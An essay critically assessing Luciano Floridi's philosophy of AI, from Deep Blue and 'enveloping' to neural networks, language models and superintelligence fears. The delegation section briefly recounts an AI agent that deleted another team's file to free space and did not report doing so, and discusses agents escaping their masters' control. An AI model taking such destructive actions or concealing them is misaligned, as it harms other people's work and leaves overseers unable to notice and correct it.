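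He could also look at how a machine gets its results. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), denies that Deep Blue's methods were entirely unlike Kasparov's. Dennett argues that, as far as we know, Kasparov's brain is also a massively parallel search engine, with excellent ways of avoiding unpromising lines.

In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, estimated that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach its level of play. People consider only the more promising moves, and they often analyse the two sides of the board somewhat separately before combining the results. Chess programmers had largely given up such methods because raw computing power won more games. McCarthy imagined a board 32 squares wide instead of eight. He thought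 people would play on it almost as well as before, while existing programs could no longer search deeply. If he was right, Deep Blue lacked an ability that human players use on all sorts of problems.

McCarthy regretted this reliance on computing power. He compared it to geneticists spending their time breeding racing fruit flies, and he wanted tournaments to limit computing power so that programmers would have to find better ideas. Floridi cites the complaint in support of his own reading, but he thinks Deep Blue succeeded because it had so little to do with strong AI. He later said in *From the Philosophy of AI to the Philosophy of Information* that McCarthy had drawn the wrong lesson, since AI should reproduce the results of intelligence without trying to reproduce the process. The two men had different goals, and Floridi's advice is better for winning at chess, while McCarthy's is better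 for learning how thinking works.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott turned the aeroplane analogy against people who denied that Deep Blue thought about chess. An aeroplane really flies, although it doesn't flap its wings, so McDermott allowed the machine a little intelligence. Floridi uses the same analogy. It supports his advice to engineers, but it is a serious difficulty for his view that their machines aren't intelligent. Anything that stays up and travels through the air under its own power is flying, however it does so. If thinking is like that, a machine can think in its own way. Floridi has to say that intelligence depends on the process as well as the result, and then flight is no longer a good comparison.

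### Washing machines, factory robots and webbots

Outside games, someone has to create the well-defined conditions that a chessboard provides. Floridi develops this point by examining the definition of a robot as an automatic machine that people can program to do various manual tasks that would require some intelligence in a human. He complains that this definition would fit even a washing machine, which cleans socks by turning them back and forth in hot, soapy water for about an hour. No person would wash socks that way, but it works. He thinks the reason we don't call the washing machine a robot is that it creates its own environment, since the drum is a complete microworld in which only one task is possible.

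A factory robot's arm needs at least six degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints can move, to reach any point around it. A human arm has seven. Floridi describes how people trained the robot arms of the 1990s by moving them through the required motions, which a computer recorded and repeated exactly. Such a machine handles unexpected events poorly, so manufacturers designed factories around it. Floridi calls this enveloping, which means adapting an environment to the capacities of the machine that works in it.

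Floridi's example of complete enveloping is the webbot, a program that acts for its user on a computer or network. Some webbots collected pages for search engines, others kept hard disks free of viruses, and one called Julia chatted with people online. They had no trouble with their surroundings because their surroundings were digital too. Factory robots of the time had to be reprogrammed to perform completely different tasks, but Floridi expected that a single webbot would one day perform many such tasks, as today's AI agents do.

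### Gardens and streets

Floridi applied the same reasoning to homes and roads. He thought robots would become ordinary goods only when people had reshaped gardens so that a machine could cut the grass, and had built streets where robotic buses could travel fast and safely.

For a few years the evidence supported Floridi. In March 2004, 13 driverless vehicles entered a 142-mile race across the Mojave desert, organised by DARPA, the American military research agency. The best covered 7.4 miles before its tyres caught fire. Floridi concluded in his later paper that nobody really knew how to make a machine navigate as well as a wasp. But in October 2005, five vehicles finished a desert course of about 132 miles.

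Driverless taxis now run on streets that nobody rebuilt for them. By January 2025, the American company Waymo's taxis had driven 56.7 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Floridi was wrong about what this would take, although the cars are not yet as common as refrigerators. His idea of a microworld has held up better. Waymo carries passengers only in areas it has already mapped in detail, so it prepares the car's information about the street rather than the street itself. Even so, the cars must deal with cyclists, roadworks and other drivers that no map includes.

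Gardens have needed less change than Floridi expected. Early robot mowers relied on a wire that the owner laid around the lawn, which is a mild form of enveloping. Many newer ones use satellite positioning and cameras instead.

Humanoid robots reverse Floridi's strategy, because their makers choose a human shape to suit places already built for people. He called a human appearance "rather useless" in a robot. In March 2024, Mercedes-Benz agreed to try out Apollo, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, in its factories. The agreement is weaker evidence against him than the taxis are, because it does not show that the robot can do the work, and a car factory is among the most orderly places a robot could be.

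### Delegation and loss of control

Floridi compares robots to slaves, and says that masters want agents that can act for them without constant supervision. But the more a master delegates, the more independent the agent has to become, and the more likely the master is to lose control of it. He lists three risks. The agent may do the job badly. It may do the job so well that the master comes to depend on it, like a boss who is lost without his secretary. Or it may become completely autonomous and free itself from the master, which he says had so far been possible only among human beings.

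Floridi thinks bad work is no great problem as long as the master can take the task back or repair the damage. But the master first has to notice the bad work, which can be hard. The AI agent that deleted another team's file to free some space did not report what it had done, so its user had no reason to step in. The agent was working in an entirely digital environment. This enveloping made the task easy to perform, but it gave the agent no information about how much the file mattered to other people.

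People depend more on machines as the machines succeed. An owner can come to depend on a machine that has no intelligence, so light AI carries the risk of dependence as much as strong AI does.

Floridi reads Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to obey people and not harm them, as a written version of the rules masters use to protect themselves. Human employees pick up equivalent rules when they start their first job, without anyone spelling them out. On Floridi's own account, machines handle such unwritten rules worst, because the rules depend on experience and context. His theory therefore gives a stronger reason to worry about delegating to machines than he draws from it.

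### The Σ fallacy and the limits of light AI

Floridi sees limits to how far light AI can be extended. He says that all the "intelligence" of a computer lies in detecting differences and drawing inferences from them. This is enough to read a bar code or win at chess, but where a task fails the five conditions badly, a computer cannot match even a sheepdog. He argues that a computer, unlike a dog, deals only with the differences between things and not with the things themselves.

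Floridi calls the opposite view the Σ fallacy, after the mathematical sign for a sum. The fallacy is to conclude that, because someone's knowledge of an object may come from a finite series of perceptions, it is nothing more than that series, and an engineer could assemble it piece by piece. Floridi objects that learning changes the learner. Once we can read, we see words where we used to see letters, and once we have studied music, we hear baroque music, or Handel's *Messiah*, instead of just a melody. With each step forward, we lose the earlier way of perceiving.

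This describes human learning well, and it counts against any plan to build a mind by adding facts to a database one at a time. But Floridi would need a separate argument to show that no machine could change as it learns, so that each experience affects how it handles the next.

Floridi concludes that if a task can be done only on the basis of knowledge, experience, a body and social relations, then no non-mimetic method is available and any strong AI project is "doomed to fail". This argument depends on the word "only", because a task may not require these things even if people rely on them to do it, as Floridi pointed out against Dreyfus. Grandmasters rely on experience and intuition, but Deep Blue won without either. To show that machines cannot do a task, Floridi would have to rule out every other way of doing it and show that machines cannot acquire experience or a body of their own.

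"Doomed" is also in tension with his concession that thinking machines are logically possible. The two claims are consistent, since many logically possible projects will never succeed, but Floridi concedes more than logical possibility. He contrasts the intelligent robot with the perpetual motion machine, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out, and says that no comparable law rules out intelligence in a machine. He could therefore fairly say that GOFAI's methods had failed and that he saw no better ones, but not that every future attempt must fail.

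Floridi ends by recommending that AI aim at augmented intelligence, meaning human intelligence helped by machines, and stop trying to create an autonomous intelligence of another kind. McCarthy had similarly suggested chess tournaments where players could use computers to check their ideas. The recommendation does not depend on the claim that strong AI is doomed. If machines can become autonomous after all, the risks Floridi saw in delegation are a better reason for it.

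## Neural networks and language models: towards "agency without intelligence"

Machines that change as they learn already existed in 1999, and Floridi devotes a long section of *Artificial Intelligence* to them. An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function that determines how strongly the unit fires. The network learns its task from examples rather than from written rules. For each example, the trainer compares the network's output with the desired one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many examples the error falls below a threshold that the trainer has chosen, and the network is ready for new data of the same kind.

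Language models are neural networks too, and developers train them largely in this way, with the next piece of a text as the desired output. So Floridi was writing about the direct predecessors of today's systems.

Floridi thought networks had succeeded because their builders had stopped imitating the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who designed the first artificial neuron in 1943, wanted to explain how a brain could reason logically. By the 1980s engineers were judging networks by their results, and he observed that networks became less like anything biological as they improved. His observation has held up well. The transformer, the design behind most language models, relates the words of a text to one another using a mathematical operation that its inventors did not take from neuroscience.

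### What networks could not do

Floridi also compiled a "gallery of errors" about networks, one of which was to suppose that they can find meaning in data. In his view, a network only maps patterns to other patterns, and the user has to decide what they mean. For example, a network that rates borrowers turns some numbers into others, and only the bank knows that the numbers concern debt.

Floridi also argued that networks create no new information, because they can extract only what their training data already contain. A network can reconstruct a burglar's face from a few snapshots only if the snapshots show the relevant features and are all of the same person. This is true, but it restricts networks less than it seems to. Theorems are already implicit in the axioms, yet mathematicians do original work to derive them. A system can also generate its own data. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero,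 given only the rules, learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself.

His most concrete criticism was that a network loses the ability to do its old task when someone retrains it on a new one. He compared it to a piece of wax, which can take any shape but only one at a time, and concluded that each network is a dedicated system. Developers still run into this problem when they train a model further on narrow material. But they can avoid much of it by training a network on many tasks together, and a large and varied collection of texts contains a great many tasks. One language model can translate poems and correct computer programs with the same weights. A user can also give it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, without changing the weights.

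Another of Floridi's arguments now counts against him. Some people regarded a network as a small-scale brain, and he objected that nobody can judge the strength of an army by watching one platoon, because some properties appear only in the whole. He said that the networks of the time had hundreds or perhaps thousands of units, while the brain had a trillion neurons (more recent estimates are about 86 billion). But if large systems have properties that small ones lack, the networks of 1999 could not show what much larger ones would do. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, yet it could do simple arithmetic and write news stories that readers could hardly tell from human ones.

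### Forecasts about language, learning and mathematics

Floridi forecast that "our present computers" would never be fluent in language, because he held that people's use of language grows out of having a body and living in a society. He approvingly quoted Descartes, who thought that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Descartes wrote that reason is a universal instrument, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, and no machine could have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

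Descartes's argument has failed along with the forecast, since a language model uses the same weights to reply to very different remarks. The computers of 1999 were certainly too slow, so a defender of Floridi might stress the word "present". But Floridi also wrote that meaning and interpretation appeared to lie beyond anything a Turing machine could compute, and today's faster computers still compute nothing that a Turing machine could not compute with enough time and memory. If he was right about meaning, then fluent conversation does not require understanding it.

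He came close to a better forecast in the same passage, where he praised statistical semantics as a promising approach to translating unrestricted texts and generating language. In statistical semantics, a computer infers the most likely meaning of a word from the words around it. Language models take this idea much further by representing each word as a long list of numbers and adjusting the list to suit the surrounding text.

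Floridi expected such methods to help human translators, but he thought translation itself too open a task for a machine. *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, the 2024 report from the annual translation competition WMT, found a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be among the best systems in most of the language pairs tested. Machine translators still made mistakes, but they were plainly doing the task Floridi had thought too open for them.

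Floridi's early view of machine learning has held up only in part. He considered general self-learning, comparable to a child's, "seemingly intractable". He thought a computer could cope with situations close to its microworld, but could not respond to a real novelty in a way that was neither random nor laid down in advance. Language models respond sensibly to requests nobody foresaw, but they still don't learn as a child does. They need far more text than any child hears, and developers usually fix the weights before release, so a model keeps what it learns in a conversation only as text. Floridi (2026), in *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish edition of a book he published in Italian in 2025, now describes AI systems as able to learn, adapt and operate autonomously.

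His claim that mathematical thinking can never be reduced to algorithms is harder to test, because a program can find a proof without thinking as mathematicians do. He also made the more practical claim that, where no mechanical procedure for proving a theorem was known, computers depended on special-purpose algorithms designed by human experts.

The invariant subspace problem was a case of this kind. It concerns linear operators, rules that transform the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted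 on 2 December 2026, signed by its model Claude, which constructs an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The proof shows that a computer can do creative mathematics at a very high level. It does not settle the rest of Floridi's claim, which is about how human mathematicians think.

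### The semantic threshold

A few years after the book, Floridi gave a fuller account of what machines lack in *From the Philosophy of AI to the Philosophy of Information*, which separates data from information. Data are uninterpreted differences, such as high versus low voltage. Information is data that are well formed and meaningful. Computers transform data according to their form, while people almost always perceive things as already meaningful.

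Floridi called this gap the semantic threshold. He thought nobody knew how to get a machine across it, because nobody understood how even animals solve the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols acquire meaning. He accepted that a computer can tell whether two things are the same or different, but thought this was far too little to produce meaning.

He illustrates the gap with the Wason selection task, a puzzle from psychology. Four cards show E, T, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Floridi says that about 5% of educated people get this right, but most have no trouble when the rule is that anyone who borrows the car must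 fill the tank. A computer solves both versions by manipulating symbols, so he expected people and machines to make different kinds of mistakes.

Language models don't fit this expectation. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that models, like people, did better on the Wason task when the rule described a realistic situation. The models may simply have learned human habits from human writing, so the result does not prove that they understand cars and petrol. But it removes a piece of Floridi's evidence, because he took the difference between human and machine mistakes as a sign that people reason from meaning and machines from form.

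Floridi's paper also uses the term "outcomism" for the principle behind light AI, that agents can reach the same result by radically different processes. He distinguishes this from functionalism, which would credit a machine with a mind if it had the right internal organisation. An outcomist can accept that a machine produces the same results as we do and still deny that it understands anything.

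### Agents without minds

Outcomism does not explain what such a machine is, if it is not a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders answered that it can be an agent. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. None of these conditions requires beliefs or intentions. Floridi and Sanders argued that such an agent can be a source of moral good or evil, although it is not responsible for its actions in the way a person is.

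Floridi still thinks along these lines. In *Il silenzio morale di Wittgenstein oggi è una colonna nel database*, a newspaper interview with Ruffilli (2026), he gives the example of a recruitment program that systematically rejects candidates with a certain surname, although perhaps none of its designers or users wanted it to. He looks for responsibility among the people who commissioned the system, designed it, or chose to approve it without checking.

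*Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L* (2015) takes a position between people who expect superintelligent machines and people who, like Searle, dismiss AI as mere symbol manipulation. Floridi argued there that machines were doing more and more tasks better than people while being "no cleverer than a toaster", and that this was possible because people had enveloped the world in devices and data. His account partly explains language models as well, since they could not have learned to write without the enormous quantity of text that people had digitized, but people wrote most of that text for one another and did not simplify it to suit a machine.

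Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti applied the idea to GPT-3 in *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* (2020). They distinguished questions whose answers reveal what kind of source produced them from questions whose answers do not. A mown lawn, similarly, does not show whether a person or a robot cut it. They expected a machine to be recognizable by its answers to questions that require an understanding of meaning and context, such as how many feet fit in a shoe, and GPT-3 handled such questions badly. They dismissed as science fiction the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general AI. Later models easily answer questions like the one about the shoe, so the test no longer distinguishes machines from people.

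### Granting the fluency, denying the intelligence

Floridi (2023) accepts that language models process text with extraordinary success, often producing results that nobody can distinguish from human work. He denies that they reason, understand, or have anything to do with the way brains handle meaning. He calls this view agency without intelligence, and *Esto no es inteligencia* develops it at length. He hopes that people will one day use "AI" as they use "horsepower", without taking the term literally. He considers the new agency as revolutionary as artificial intelligence would have been, but different in kind.

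Much of this comes from the 1999 chapter. Floridi still holds that machines can achieve results without copying the mind. He also complained in 1999 that Turing's followers had redescribed people as computers to fit their theory, as if a balloonist had filled all the birds with hot air to make them fly like balloons. The 2026 edition has a chapter on the same habit of describing machines as minds and minds as machines.

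Floridi's view of language has changed. In *Artificial Intelligence* he wrote that mastering a language well enough for the Turing test "already counts as a significant instance of a fully-grown human intelligence". He now accepts that machines write as well as people but denies that they have any intelligence. In 1999 he described the required skill as the ability to converse satisfactorily without giving away that one is a machine, and language models have that ability. His description counts against the possible reply that "mastering" always meant understanding, and that the models therefore haven't mastered language.

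Ruffilli asked Floridi about ChatGPT as something nobody had foreseen. Floridi replied that the kind of thing it is had not surprised him (it was no surprise "on the ontological level"). He was surprised by how quickly it entered people's homes and how casually they entrusted parts of their mental lives to it. His answer is consistent with outcomism, but he did not mention the forecast that computers would never be fluent.

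In the same interview, he explains how a model can be fluent without understanding. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which a word's meaning depends on how people use it within a shared way of life. A model reproduces the surface patterns of this use without sharing that way of life. It can use the word "hunger" without ever being hungry, and it risks nothing by what it says. Floridi therefore calls it a parasite on the language game. He thinks models do so well partly because many everyday exchanges are ritualised, which recalls his remark about ELIZA and dinner at a college high table. Ritual accounts for fluent small talk better than it accounts for mathematical proofs.

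### The case that the models are intelligent

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have human-level intelligence. They judge general intelligence by the breadth and depth of what a system can do, the way people judge each other's intelligence. They don't require perfection or expertise in every field, since no human would qualify. They also hold that a system can be intelligent without being an agent, nearly the opposite of Floridi's view.

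Floridi can answer that similar results do not prove a similar process, but he then has to say what the model's process lacks. His answer is meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts. A person understands "uncle" largely by knowing how uncles are related to parents and brothers. If a model's internal states stand in the right relations to one another, they have at least some of the meaning that human concepts have.

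*Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, suggests that models can develop such states. They trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could read off from the model's internal activity which squares held which pieces. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. The model was therefore using a representation of the board, not just repeating common sequences of moves. However, Othello is a microworld in Floridi's sense, so the experiment does not show that a model represents hunger or marriage equally well.

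Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from a case close to Floridi's parasite. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm", because they belong to a community that has long used the word for those trees. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a model's training data have the same history, so the model's words may refer in the same way. On this view, people are often parasites on the language game too. Floridi would presumably answer that people also take part in the way of life that gives the game its point.

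That is a good answer for hunger and fear but a poor one for arithmetic, because a person can grasp what an even number is without feeling anything or having anything at stake. Floridi's strongest point is that language models do not share human life, but this supports only the claim that they do not understand the parts of language that depend on it. He would need a further argument for his claim that they understand nothing at all.

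### Fears of superintelligence

Floridi's view of AI also leads him to reject fears of superintelligence. In the 2015 article he attributes three beliefs to people he calls Singularitarians: superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, it could come to dominate humanity, and the present generation must prevent it or make it benign. He considers an alien invasion a more reasonable worry. He answers arguments from the exponential growth of computing power with a joke from *The Economist*. The average American turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, and at that rate turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years.

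In July 2013, Eric Schmidt of Google reported that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi offered a bet against this. He promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner gold medal by July 2018, but none did.

His main argument was that nobody knew how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. This is hard to reconcile with light AI, which assumes that engineers can get a result without understanding how nature gets it. The builders of language models had no theory of how the brain produces speech.

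Floridi has not softened his critique since. In Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), an interview from December, he attributes the theory of an AI apocalypse to disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. The introduction to his September interview with Fontevecchia (2026), *No debemos intentar frenar la IA*, summarises his view that AI acts and produces effects without understanding anything. He does think some fear is healthy, because AI is an extremely powerful tool. In Italpress' *Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati e l'impatto ambientale* (2026), he says the real fears are who controls what, the data, and the environmental impact.

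Those are serious problems, but they don't make the other danger less likely, and a warning can be true even if the people who spread it profit from it. Agency without intelligence is also less reassuring than Floridi suggests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the worry, defines superintelligence by how far it outperforms people and leaves open whether it is conscious. An agent that pursues a goal more effectively than people can stop it is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing. Floridi's own worry that masters will lose control of their agents doesn't depend on the agents understanding anything either. To rule the danger out, he would have to show that agency without intelligence can't become that effective, but in *Esto no es inteligencia* he writes that its only limit is our own intelligence.
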